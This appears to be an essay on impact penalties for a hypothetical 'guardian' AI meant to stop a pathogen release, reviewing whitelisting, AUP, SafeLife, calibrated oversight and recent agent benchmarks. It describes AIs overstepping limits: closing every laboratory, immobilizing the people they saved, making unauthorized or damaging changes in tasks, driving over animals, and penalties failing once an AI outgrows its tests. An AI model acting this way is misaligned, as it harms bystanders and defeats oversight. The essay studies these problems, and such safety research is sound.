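Three examples from the literature on low-impact AI show why such a rule is hard to write. In the first, an AI cures cancer, so death rates fall, hospitals lose income and the population grows. In the second, an AI paints all cars pink. If it uses ordinary paint, people gasp when they see their cars, but if the paint consists of tiny self-copying machines, they may keep copying themselves and consume bystanders. In the third, an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant and the shutdown releases radioactivity. People would accept the lower death rates and the gasps, but not the machines or the leak, although all of these result from doing the task.

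If the penalty covers all of the task's consequences, the AI has a reason to prevent the good ones too. It might kill as many people as it cures, which is a form of offsetting. If designers exempt everything that follows from the task, they also exempt the self-copying machines and the radioactivity. They could exempt only the consequences people like, but then someone has to specify those, and the penalty was meant to spare designers that work.

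A more precise measure of an impact's size does not help tell protection from side effects. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction that produces the least waste may produce mostly poison, while another produces more waste but only harmless substances such as oxygen. If λ is high, the AI leaves the plant idle, and if λ is low, it may release the poison. The AI would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. Designers could weight each change by its value to people, but Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of weights an open problem.

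### What most ways of doing the task have in common

One proposed solution needs no list of values. It treats a consequence as a side effect if only a few ways of doing the task would cause it. For example, almost any way of painting a car pink lets people see that it is pink, but few ways set off self-copying machines, so only setting off the machines would count as a side effect.

At first, this rule gives the right answer in the laboratory example. Every successful way of stopping the release prevents the outbreak, so the rule exempts that effect. Of the three options, only the global closure shuts laboratories that posed no danger, so those closures count as impact and the guardian prefers the freeze.

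But the answer depends on how designers count the plans for doing the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the guardian can close a laboratory in ten ways, such as cutting its power or jamming its locks, and that designers count every distinct plan that closes the dangerous one. Each plan either leaves a given harmless laboratory open or closes it in one of the ten ways, so ten out of eleven plans close it. Closing harmless laboratories then counts as a typical consequence of the task and is exempt from the penalty. Sorting the plans into "warn", "freeze" and "close everything" avoids this, but then whoever sorts them decides what is typical.

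The rule also exempts any harm that most methods share. If most ways of shutting down a reactor leak some radioactivity, a leak of the usual size is exempt, although people would want the AI to look for the rare way that leaks nothing. This matters for a guardian because different ways of using force often cause the same harms. If nine out of ten ways to stop a missile launch kill the crew, the rule gives the guardian no reason to look for the one that spares them.

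Lindner and colleagues suggest looking at causes instead, using a causal graph, a map of which states of the world cause which others. The consequences of a task are the states that its goal state causes. They propose that an AI should leave those consequences alone and remain free to undo everything else. The proposal is meant to prevent offsetting, but it could also be used to decide what to exempt from the impact penalty. In the laboratory example, the goal state is "no release". People stay healthy because of it, so their health is exempt. The locked doors helped bring it about, so the penalty still applies to them.

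This handles the locks better than counting does, but designers would need a causal graph of the world, and the graph's level of detail affects which effects are exempt. If one node stands for "the car has a pink coating", the spread of the self-copying machines is exempt because it follows from the goal state, but it is not exempt if colour and material have separate nodes.

The guardian's intentions would be a worse guide. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. An agent intends the outcomes it desires and those that help to bring them about, but not every outcome it foresees. In one example, Bob knows that his decision will destroy Alice's car but does not intend to destroy it. A guardian that closes every laboratory to be sure of stopping one release intends the closures, because they are its means of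 stopping the release, so an exemption for intended effects would cover all of them.

### Loopholes for a single good result

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) argued in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the source of the comparison with inaction, that designers cannot list every harm in advance but often have a clear idea of the one good result they want. They therefore proposed narrow loopholes in the penalty to allow that result. The penalty compares two predictions of the future, one given that the AI was switched on and one given that it never was, and most of the loopholes change what the two predictions have in common.

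The simplest loophole leaves the AI's output out of the penalty. Suppose the AI's job is to send a message. The designers set up another system that sends a random message if the AI stays off, so that any message has a tiny chance of appearing without the AI. They then compare the world in which the AI sent its message with one in which the random system happened to send the same message. The message and people's responses to it appear in both worlds, so the penalty covers only the AI's influence by other routes, such as escaping from its computer. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that this does not make the message itself safe.

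A guardian that only gives advice could therefore persuade the authorities to close every laboratory, and the penalty would not count the closures. The loophole is even larger for a guardian that acts directly. Its output consists of commands to locks, networks and machines, so exempting that output would exempt everything it does on purpose.

Another loophole exempts an announced success from the penalty. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners announce that the advice was good if they are ten times richer a year later. The penalty then compares only worlds with that announcement, so it compares those in which the AI was on and the owners got rich with those in which it was off and they got rich from a lucky random tip. The owners are rich in both, so their wealth isn't penalized, but the AI would still be penalized for seizing control of the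 economy to produce it. The owners use the announcement only to choose which worlds to compare. They must not make it the AI's goal, because the AI could bring it about without giving good advice.

This works only if success without the AI is reasonably likely. If the AI's task is to pick the best of a thousand stocks, a random choice would succeed one time in a thousand, and nothing else about the world would have to be unusual for that to happen. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway.

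For the laboratory, the announcement could be that a year has passed without a release. The original example assumes that the release would always happen if the guardian did nothing, so there is no world without a release to compare with. Suppose instead that an equipment fault would stop the release 1% of the time, and that governments would close every laboratory in the world 0.1% of the time. Then in about 91% of the worlds without a release, a fault stopped it and the other laboratories are still open. Compared with those worlds, freezing one laboratory is a small change and closing them all is a large one, so the exemption works as intended.

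Now suppose that the people behind the release are so careful that a fault would stop them only once in 100,000 attempts, while the chance of a global closure is still 0.1%. In about 99% of the worlds without a release, every laboratory is closed. If the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, closing them all has almost no impact and freezing only one has an impact of about 90, so the penalty now favours the drastic option. The harder a threat is to stop, the more unusual are the worlds where it fails without the guardian, and people would want a guardian mainly for threats that are hard to stop.

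### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two low-impact AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser that could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. Alice must therefore give the correct x-coordinate for the laser, and Bob the y-coordinate. Each is almost certain that the other is on, but its goal and its penalty apply only to worlds in which the other is off.

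In a world without Bob, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses no matter what Alice does. Alice can therefore earn its reward by giving the right x-coordinate and still have little impact in that world. The same reasoning applies to Bob. In reality both are on, so the laser receives both coordinates and deflects the asteroid. But if Alice hid something dangerous in its output or tried to escape, that would have an effect even without Bob, so the penalty would cover it.

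Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and see each other. Alice then has to act as if Bob were off while observing that Bob is on. It would need complicated explanations for what it sees, and nobody can predict what it would do. A guardian could hardly avoid this problem, since its job includes watching the world for threats. Even if the two AIs never saw each other, each could tell from a single deflected asteroid that the other was on.

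The scheme also depends on the task having a fixed target and splitting into two halves, each useless without the other. Neither penalty covers the combined effect of the halves. This is safe in the asteroid case because the designers chose the target themselves. If two AIs had to choose jointly which laboratories to close, neither penalty would count the closures that required both AIs.

One possible extension would let each AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", on the assumption that the other AI is off, and then apply them when the other is on. But a terrible concept can fit the same cases. "Nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also describes low impact as long as the other AI is off. This concept looks artificial to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule out such concepts. They compare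 the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word that fits every green thing examined so far but would apply to blue things later.

### Listing the changes a guardian may make

Designers could also list the kinds of change an AI may make and penalize all others. Alex Turner, who later developed AUP, proposed this in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018) under the pen name TurnTrout, and called it whitelisting. The AI divides its surroundings into objects and estimates what each one is, for instance 95% likely to be a vase and 5% a heap of shards. If an action shifts these probabilities, the AI incurs a penalty in proportion to the shift, unless the change is on the list. The AI can learn the list from videos of acceptable changes. Each entry covers a change in one direction only, so the list can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one.

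TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with a whitelist had no side effects as long as its simulated sensors were not too noisy. Whitelisting is attractive mainly because a missing entry leads to a missed opportunity instead of a harm. This is much less reassuring for a guardian, because the opportunity it misses may be a chance to stop an outbreak.

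Whitelisting seems to treat the averted outbreak well, since people who stay healthy have not changed and their health adds no penalty. But a whitelisting AI also interferes with other people by trying to stop changes they cause. TurnTrout calls such an AI "clingy" and warns that it might put objects into protected stasis. A commenter objected that a whitelist for a cancer cure would have to include all the important long-term consequences, such as longer lives. TurnTrout replied that clinginess was still the main issue, because people who survive go on to break things, so a clingy AI would probably cure them and then put them in stasis. A clingy guardian would have the same reason to immobilize the people it had saved from the outbreak.

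One way to reduce clinginess is to set a quota for each kind of change, so that the AI is penalized only when the change happens more often than it would have without the AI. For a guardian facing an outbreak, this has the same flaw as an inaction baseline, because the quota for deaths includes everyone the outbreak would have killed without the guardian.

The entries are also hard to write. If the list permits turning an open laboratory into a locked one, the guardian may lock all of them, so the entry would have to specify which laboratories, for how long and on what evidence. Leaving the AI to work this out from examples is risky. As another commenter observed, an AI that has seen people repaint a few tiles should conclude that any tile may become any colour, but an AI that controls traffic lights should not conclude the same about them. Whitelisting also fails to penalise damage to information.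 An AI that wiped a hard drive with a magnet would incur no penalty, because the drive would still be the same kind of object. This would be a serious gap in a guardian that worked through computer networks.

Recent tests of AI agents define side effects in a similar way, by what the user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 11 leading models and 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but traps without any ambiguity still led to such changes 8.4% of the time. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for instance by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. The user may not notice the damage, because the task appears to have gone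 well. The limits of what is authorized are easier to set for an office task, where the user knows roughly what the work should touch, than for a threat that has not appeared yet.

### A mandate that is never finished

Several of these rules need a point when the task is done. The causal test starts from a goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks without one. The loophole for success also requires a success to announce. A guardian's mandate to prevent catastrophes has no such point, because a year without a catastrophe does not complete it.

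The mandate is also so broad that almost any change could fall under it. A guardian could count closing a harmless laboratory as prevention because an accident might happen there, or count keeping it open as prevention because its staff might develop a vaccine. It could justify reading private messages, fixing the price of grain or removing a head of state as ways of preventing a war. A penalty that exempts whatever counts as protection may therefore exempt everything the guardian does.

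A commenter on TurnTrout's post raised a similar case, asking how an AI could avoid side effects if its task was to win a war. It would have to spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely, but it could not value civilian lives so highly that an enemy using human shields became unbeatable. The commenter argued that this takes a detailed model of people's values, and that an AI with such a model would not need a separate method for avoiding side effects. TurnTrout answered that people may not know whether the AI has the right values, so an impact measure is still worth having as an extra safeguard, like an off-switch.

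Another participant suggested narrower goals, such as a particular variable having a particular value at a particular time. Designers could then list the effects they expect, judge whether these are acceptable, and check for later consequences that the listed effects do not explain. A war would be too hard to define in this way, so the AI should get specific military objectives instead. A sceptic doubted that anyone could judge the effects without a full account of human values. For example, an AI that makes money should sell useful gadgets, not run a Ponzi scheme or sell gadgets that might catch fire. One response was that the judgement can be cautious without being complete, since designers may want an AI neither to cause something nor to prevent it.

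This approach would replace a guardian's mandate with a series of single tasks, such as keeping one pathogen inside one building until the end of June. Each task would have an end state, and closing other laboratories would clearly not be part of it. But someone would have to notice every threat in time to set the task. If the guardian set its own tasks, it could word them as broadly as the original mandate.

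### Good and bad interference

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* (Schimpf and Fluri, 2022) argues that existing methods cannot tell good large-scale interference from bad. Schimpf and Fluri reason that people will want to use an AI that shares their values, and that such an AI may have to take drastic steps nobody can foresee. For instance, it might have to melt the world's GPUs to stop the development of hostile AIs. A method that blocks every high-impact action would therefore block some that people need. Designers cannot avoid this by rewarding each needed action individually, because they do not know in advance which actions will be needed.

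They applied the argument to three methods. With some baselines and measures, relative reachability would allow an AI to take drastic steps to save humanity, but by itself it cannot distinguish these from drastic steps to avoid being switched off. AUP aims to prevent both. The third method gives the AI a bonus for keeping future tasks achievable. Krakovna and colleagues hoped to derive a definition of side effects from this bonus automatically. They suggested that designers could use human feedback to learn which future tasks matter, but that would make the definition depend on people's values again.

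Schimpf and Fluri also describe how the future-task bonus could fail completely. The bonus covers only tasks that would have been achievable if the guardian had done nothing. If a hostile AI would have destroyed the Earth in that case, no task qualifies and the bonus is zero whatever the guardian does. The guardian then follows its original reward without restraint, even if it has prevented the hostile AI from being built. They present this as a hypothesis, but it follows fairly directly from how the bonus works.

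The wider argument assumes that humanity will rely on an AI to protect it from other AIs. Schimpf and Fluri acknowledge this and name the alternative of banning progress in AI research and not building such systems. They ran no experiments and examined three of about ten existing methods, though they expect the others to fall short too. Assuming that the AI already shares human values also creates some tension, because such an AI could judge for itself which interventions are good and would have less need of an impact penalty. The conflict is harder to escape for a guardian whose values nobody can verify.

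### How much would designers have to specify?

Without a general rule for recognizing good effects, designers might try to describe the acceptable outcomes directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information this takes. In their model, a highly capable AI pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the AI brought them about. For its expected performance to stay above a safety threshold V, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

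information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

D(V, ε) = V × log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

Each outcome has an average probability, across the environments a capable AI might face, that the AI could bring it about if it tried. The highest of these averages is p. ε is close to zero if pursuing an arbitrary objective almost always ends badly. D increases as ε falls, and typically grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designers must describe roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because any particular one will probably be impossible.

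A guardian would need a contingency plan of this kind. Its designers might describe freezing the dangerous laboratory as acceptable, but the laboratory might turn out to be on a ship or protected by an army. They would then need a second choice, a third and so on, for every kind of threat. Marklund and colleagues estimate that, for a coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

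The theorem's bound can also be much smaller. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million (invented numbers), it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. The larger estimate depends on safe outcomes being almost unimaginably rare among all possible ones. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, although people routinely generalize from one case to the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, but they leave other forms of generalization to future work.

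They see two ways to reduce the risk. Designers can limit the AI's capabilities, which also limits the threats a guardian can stop, or let it keep learning what people want while it works.

An impact penalty may also avoid the bound because of its inaction baseline. The theorem assumes that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what people's preferences reveal, but the baseline adds such information because it depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. The bound therefore applies to exemptions that designers write in advance, but not necessarily to a penalty measured against this baseline. For a guardian, however, the baseline is a world with an outbreak, which gives the AI little information about which laboratories people would want to keep open.

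## Setting the strength of the penalty, and what happens when it is wrong

Even if the designers find a rule that exempts the right effects, so that the averted outbreak no longer counts against the guardian, they still have to choose λ, the penalty per unit of impact. Under that rule, warning the authorities in the laboratory example scores 30 − λ, freezing the one laboratory scores 90 − 10λ, closing every laboratory scores 99 − 100λ, and doing nothing scores 0.

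Closing every laboratory instead of one adds 9 to the expected reward and 90 to the impact, so it scores higher only if λ is below 9/90, or 0.1. Freezing instead of warning adds 60 to the reward and 9 to the impact, so it scores higher if λ is below about 6.67. Warning scores higher than doing nothing if λ is below 30.

Now suppose another laboratory holds a pathogen that would do 100 times as much harm, so stopping its release is worth 10,000. The options have the same success rates and impacts as before, and every boundary is 100 times higher.

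| Response (invented numbers) | λ when the release matters 100 | λ when it matters 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Close every such laboratory | below 0.1 | below 10 |
| Freeze that laboratory | 0.1 to 6.67 | 10 to 667 |
| Warn the authorities | 6.67 to 30 | 667 to 3,000 |
| Do nothing | above 30 | above 3,000 |

The two ranges of λ for freezing one laboratory do not overlap. At λ = 1, the guardian freezes one laboratory in the first case but closes all of them in the second. At λ = 100, it stands by in the first case and freezes one laboratory in the second.

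### Should both threats get the same response?

There is a fair argument that they should not. The extra nine percentage points of safety are worth 9 against the smaller threat and 900 against the larger one, but the world loses the same laboratories in both cases. Health authorities reason this way when they close a restaurant over food poisoning but a whole city over a plague. If the guardian measured impact well and judged the stakes correctly, a constant λ would be a reasonable exchange rate between the two.

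But designers add the penalty because they don't fully trust the reward. Lindner and colleagues quote the inventors of AUP, who interpret λ as the designers' estimate of how badly they may have specified the reward. A larger threat doesn't make the reward more trustworthy, and may make it less so, because the guardian's estimate of the stakes can be wrong. At λ = 1, a guardian that overrates the smaller threat by slightly more than a factor of ten will close every laboratory in the world.

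Armstrong and Levinstein propose a ceiling on the task reward, low enough for the AI to approach easily, so that no enormous gain can offset the penalty for an enormous impact. With a ceiling of 100, the guardian treats both threats alike, but if it can deal with only one, it has no reason to choose the worse. A ceiling of 500 still gives it more reward for dealing with the larger threat, and any λ between 0.5 and 6.67 then leads to a freeze in both cases. In this example, the two ranges of λ that produce a freeze overlap as long as stopping one threat is worth less than about 67 times as much as stopping the other.

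Designers can use the same λ for every threat if they compress the differences in how the reward function scores threats. They could also keep λ fixed and vary the permitted impact with the threat. It seems hard to defend a guardian that goes from acting on one laboratory to acting on all of them only because a number in its reward function grew.

### Too strong and too weak

Above λ = 30, the guardian facing the smaller threat does nothing, and its designers will notice. Between 6.67 and 30, it warns the authorities, and the release still goes ahead seven times out of ten. At λ = 10, the warning scores 20 and the freeze −10, so the guardian rejects an option that would triple the chance of success. This may be worse than doing nothing, because the guardian appears to be working and the authorities might reasonably assume that it is handling the threat.

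When λ is below 0.1, the penalty is too small to change what the guardian does. At λ = 0.05, closing every laboratory scores 94 after a penalty of 5, while the freeze scores 89.5, so the guardian still closes every laboratory, as it would with no penalty.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, works out a general version of this failure in a toy world. An AI can bring water to thirsty people, which earns a reward of 3, or neglect them and carry on with a task of its own. Neglecting them becomes the better choice once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 plus the penalty. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 only raises that threshold from 13 to 1,003, so no finite penalty is enough if the reward can grow without limit. Multiplying the value of a harmful act by a small fraction, instead of subtracting a penalty, also fails if a one-off reward is large enough.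 A guardian is exposed to this failure because the harm in a catastrophe, and with it the reward for preventing one, has no obvious upper limit.

### When every act scores the maximum

Sometimes no value of λ helps, because the deviation measure gives very different actions the same score. Any act eventually changes the weather, so if the measure has a maximum, a phone call and a global closure may both reach it.

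Suppose that every act in the laboratory example, including the warning, has an impact of 100. The three options then score 30, 90 and 99, each minus 100λ. Closing every laboratory always scores highest of the three, but doing nothing beats it once λ exceeds 0.99. No value of λ now makes the guardian choose freezing, so it either does nothing or uses the most force it has. If even its idle computations disturb the world enough to have an impact of 100, the penalty is the same for all four options and the guardian closes every laboratory at any λ. The constant unreachability penalty in the Sushi world was a small example of this.

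Testing might not reveal the problem. An AI with a crude picture of the world traces few consequences of a phone call, so the call seems to have much less impact than a closure. If the AI later learns to trace consequences in finer detail, it may find that both actions affect everything. The penalty would stop working after the AI had become more capable, and perhaps after people could no longer switch it off.

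Armstrong and Levinstein encountered an extreme form of saturation when they looked for a way to measure the difference between worlds with the AI on and worlds with it off. The standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite if something possible under one distribution is impossible under the other. Here the AI is on in every world of one distribution and off in every world of the other, so the divergence is infinite before the AI has done anything. They mention bounded alternatives but leave open whether any would work.

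Their more promising suggestion is to count only changes that someone could have predicted. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently as a result, and decides the outcome. They argue that this should not count as a high impact, because many other trivial things could have swung the election. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar measure, which compares probabilities averaged over every disturbance the AI did not cause, but as of 2021 they knew of no working version.

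This would help a guardian, because closing every laboratory will predictably stop a great deal of research, while nobody can predict how a phone call will affect the weather. But a careless version of the rule would also excuse harm that is merely hard to trace, such as the harm from poison released into a river when the guardian can't tell who will drink from it.

### When remote possibilities dominate

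A penalty with no maximum has a different weakness, which is that a very unlikely impact can outweigh everything else if it is large enough. This can happen when an AI is uncertain about its impact and weighs each possible impact by its probability. Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task reward but deliberately leave the penalty uncapped, so that more impact always means a larger penalty.

Suppose the guardian sees a one-in-a-billion chance that freezing the laboratory will set off a chain of events with an impact of ten trillion (again an invented figure). This alone adds 10,000 to the expected impact, compared with 10 from the locked doors. At λ = 1, the guardian does not freeze the laboratory. It may then spend all its effort on making such chains slightly less likely, for example by repeatedly checking its own hardware, because nothing else it could do affects its score as much. To avoid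 this, the probability of an impact has to fall faster than its size grows. A formula can easily break this condition if it divides by a quantity that can come close to zero, because the penalty then becomes enormous in some conceivable world. Here too, an AI that cannot yet imagine such worlds would pass its tests.

A ceiling on the penalty fixes this but brings back saturation. If the ceiling is 100 and closing every laboratory has already reached it, the guardian can close every hospital too without increasing the penalty. Without a ceiling on the reward, the same problem occurs in reverse, since a far-fetched catastrophe could be large enough to draw the guardian away from the laboratory. Designers probably need both ceilings, and where they set them then matters about as much as λ does.

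### Turning the penalty down slowly

The most obvious way to find λ, according to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI does something useful. They do not think this is especially safe, because designers who don't know the right value also don't know how large the steps should be. The designers might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing and then skip the safe range in a single step.

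In the laboratory example, designers who start λ at 1,000 and subtract 10 each time see a long stretch of inaction, then warnings at 20 and 10, and then the closure of every laboratory at 0. Halving λ each time would work better, since it reaches 3.9, within the range for freezing, on the eighth step. But this works because the range spans a factor of 67, which the designers would not know beforehand.

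There may also be no safe range. Suppose the freeze works only 35% of the time instead of 90%, and nothing else changes. It still works more often than a warning and has a tenth of the impact of the global closure. But it scores higher than the warning only if λ is below 0.56, and higher than the closure only if λ is above 0.71, so the guardian won't choose it at any λ. As the designers lower λ past about 0.70, the guardian switches directly from issuing warnings to closing every laboratory in the world.

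Armstrong and Levinstein give another reason why the safe range might not exist, which they regard as the central one. People notice, report and comment on what an AI has done, and the news may affect AI development, economic policy or even philosophy. If the AI can predict these effects and the penalty counts them, the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. News that an AI had stopped a pandemic, for example, would be hard to contain.

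A guardian's designers also can't learn what a new value of λ does until the guardian faces a real threat. They can test values in simulation, but the range that works there depends on the simulated stakes, and the table above shows how far that range moves when the stakes change.

### Tuning against a known score

Researchers have avoided this obstacle by tuning λ in worlds where they know the right answer. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty in each of their grid worlds. They kept the value that did best at the end of training on a performance score that the agent never saw and that represented what its designers wanted. Because their results for Sushi, Vase and Box show each penalty at the best of these eight strengths, the failures are more convincing than the successes.

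A guardian's designers have no such score, and would hardly need the penalty if they did.

The fairest early test of whether a setting carries over to new tasks comes from SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to measure progress on avoiding side effects. At the time, they thought impact measures such as AUP needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, but not for leaving the green patterns around it alone.

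In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with AUP on four kinds of SafeLife task. The penalty preserved the agent's ability to pursue a single other goal, which a small neural network generated after the agent had explored at random. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells' final positions with where they would have been without the agent. They tuned their settings on one kind of task and used them on all four.

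On the task used for tuning, the penalized agent caused 28% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. On the other three tasks it caused 39%, 63% and about 75%. It earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two of the four tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. A cruder penalty on any departure from the starting state often prevented more side effects in tasks where nothing changed unless the agent acted. But in the one task where cells appeared at random, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

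For the main tests, they raised λ during training to a final value of 0.1. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values. The only higher values they tried were 1 and 5, so the penalty that paralysed the agent was between ten and fifty times as strong as one that worked well. That gap is smaller than the hundredfold difference in stakes between the two laboratories.

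These were good results for their time, and they at least partly answered the doubt about large worlds. But the main tests used the same worlds the agents had trained in. Turner and colleagues also note that AUP does not stop an agent from making serious mistakes while it is learning. In their setup, λ started low and rose, the reverse of what Armstrong and Levinstein describe. Starting low is harmless in a simulation but would be reckless in a guardian already at work.

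### Deciding what is permitted before the task

Designers could also set a limit on impact directly, which people often find easier to state than a penalty strength. Lindner and colleagues explain that λ corresponds to such a limit, because the best choice under a penalty of strength λ is also the best choice under some fixed limit.

In the laboratory example, any limit from 10 up to just below 100 makes the guardian freeze the one laboratory, whether the release is weighted at 100 or 10,000. The guardian does this even when the freeze works only 35% of the time, a case in which no λ would have selected it. A limit therefore solves the problems of scale and the missing range, but it has the rigidity that would have ruled out the omelette. For example, a guardian with a limit of 50 that found the pathogen in six laboratories could freeze only five of them.

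Balogh defends a version of the hard rule, a veto that fixes the set of permitted actions before the AI uses its own reward to choose among them. Balogh proves that if the AI's values for actions can be any number, and the rule leaves the values of permitted actions unchanged, only an infinite penalty on forbidden actions keeps every choice within the set. If the values always lie between −M and M, a penalty above 2M is enough, because a forbidden action's value can exceed a permitted one's by at most 2M. A guardian whose values run from −100 to 100 therefore needs a penalty above 200, or above 20,000 if the stakes can be 100 times larger.

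When no available action meets the standard, Balogh's veto permits those that come closest. A guardian would need a provision like this, since every way of stopping a release may harm someone. But the proof takes the permitted set as given, and the experiments use small worlds in which Balogh defines every kind of harm in advance. Someone would have to define the permitted set for a guardian, and would face the same problem as anyone writing a whitelist.

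### Raising the penalty after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do not try to find λ in advance. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several overseers score every action open to the AI, and so they score a cautious baseline action too. The overseers can be weaker AI models or any other scoring rule. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline. After each action the method adjusts λ:

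next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how bad the outcome was, from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the designers are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α and η both at 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01, so nine steps with no loss cancel one with a loss of 1.

Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 decisions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

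Here λ₀ is the starting strength, and λ̄ is the strength at which the AI takes the baseline action in every situation. The second term shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but it requires that the baseline action never causes a loss and that someone observes each loss when it happens. A bounded delay in observing losses only adds to the second term.

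The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for different kinds of wrongdoing. The baseline was whichever option involved the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The table gives the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

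| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets, which a fixed λ could not have guaranteed. The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. Rewards varied considerably from run to run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

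This seems the best method considered here for an agent that makes thousands of small, recoverable mistakes, but a guardian's worst mistakes are rare and irreversible. A target of 0.1% allows ten full losses in 10,000 decisions, and the bound counts ten pandemics the same as ten needlessly locked doors if the designers score each as a full loss. The rule also reacts only after a loss, which is too late if nothing is left to protect.

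Long periods of calm make the problem worse. Suppose a guardian starts at λ = 1, with η = 0.1 and α = 0.001. Every quiet decision lowers λ by 0.0001, so after 9,000 of them λ reaches 0.1. If a threat appears then, the guardian closes every laboratory in the world. The loss raises λ to about 0.2, back in the range for freezing, but only after the laboratories have been closed.

With the same settings, λ̄ is 3,000 if the guardian might ever meet the larger of the two threats. The bound on the average loss then stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, for roughly the first 30,000 decisions.

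The assumption about the baseline is perhaps the most serious difficulty. In a text game, the least harmful option is a safe fallback, but if a guardian's baseline is to do nothing, falling back on it lets the outbreak happen. If the designers count that outbreak as a loss, the rule raises λ and makes the guardian even less likely to act next time, although it failed by doing too little. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and that designers should combine it with monitoring of individual actions.

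### What current agents give up to avoid harm

Language-model agents usually have no explicit λ, but researchers can observe how much they will give up to avoid harm that nobody asked them to avoid. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without losing fuel or swerve, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Hitting a rock took 10 units, and every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so the models were taking fuel losses into account.

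When the instructions said the team would be scored on moral conduct, among other things, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Terra also brought in the most corn, so it gave up little corn by sparing the animals. Some models drove over animals even when going around them had no disadvantage.

An agent with a fixed λ would swerve whenever the loss from a detour was up to some limit, and never above it. Claude Sonnet 5 instead came closest to a smooth trade-off, driving over 17% of the animals when a detour lost it 1 unit and 39% when it lost 8. Wording mattered more than the size of the loss. All six reasoning models that Brazilek and colleagues could compare drove over at least 84% of the animals without the mention of morality, but five of the six stayed below 6% with it. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, without mentioning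 animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. An inert passage of the same length had no such effect.

The game used small prices, and nobody had trained the models with an impact penalty. The result still suggests that designers should not rely on instructions to set how strongly a guardian is restrained, since a guardian would need long operating instructions of its own.

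### The first developer to set it too weak

A developer can also weaken the penalty on purpose. Alex Turner listed reasons for pessimism about impact measures, including some he shared and others he thought an intelligent critic might reasonably raise. One concerns a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to give it the right values. Everyone then depends on low-impact AIs to reach a stable and good future, and the first developer to set the penalty too weak, or drop it, undoes everyone else's caution.

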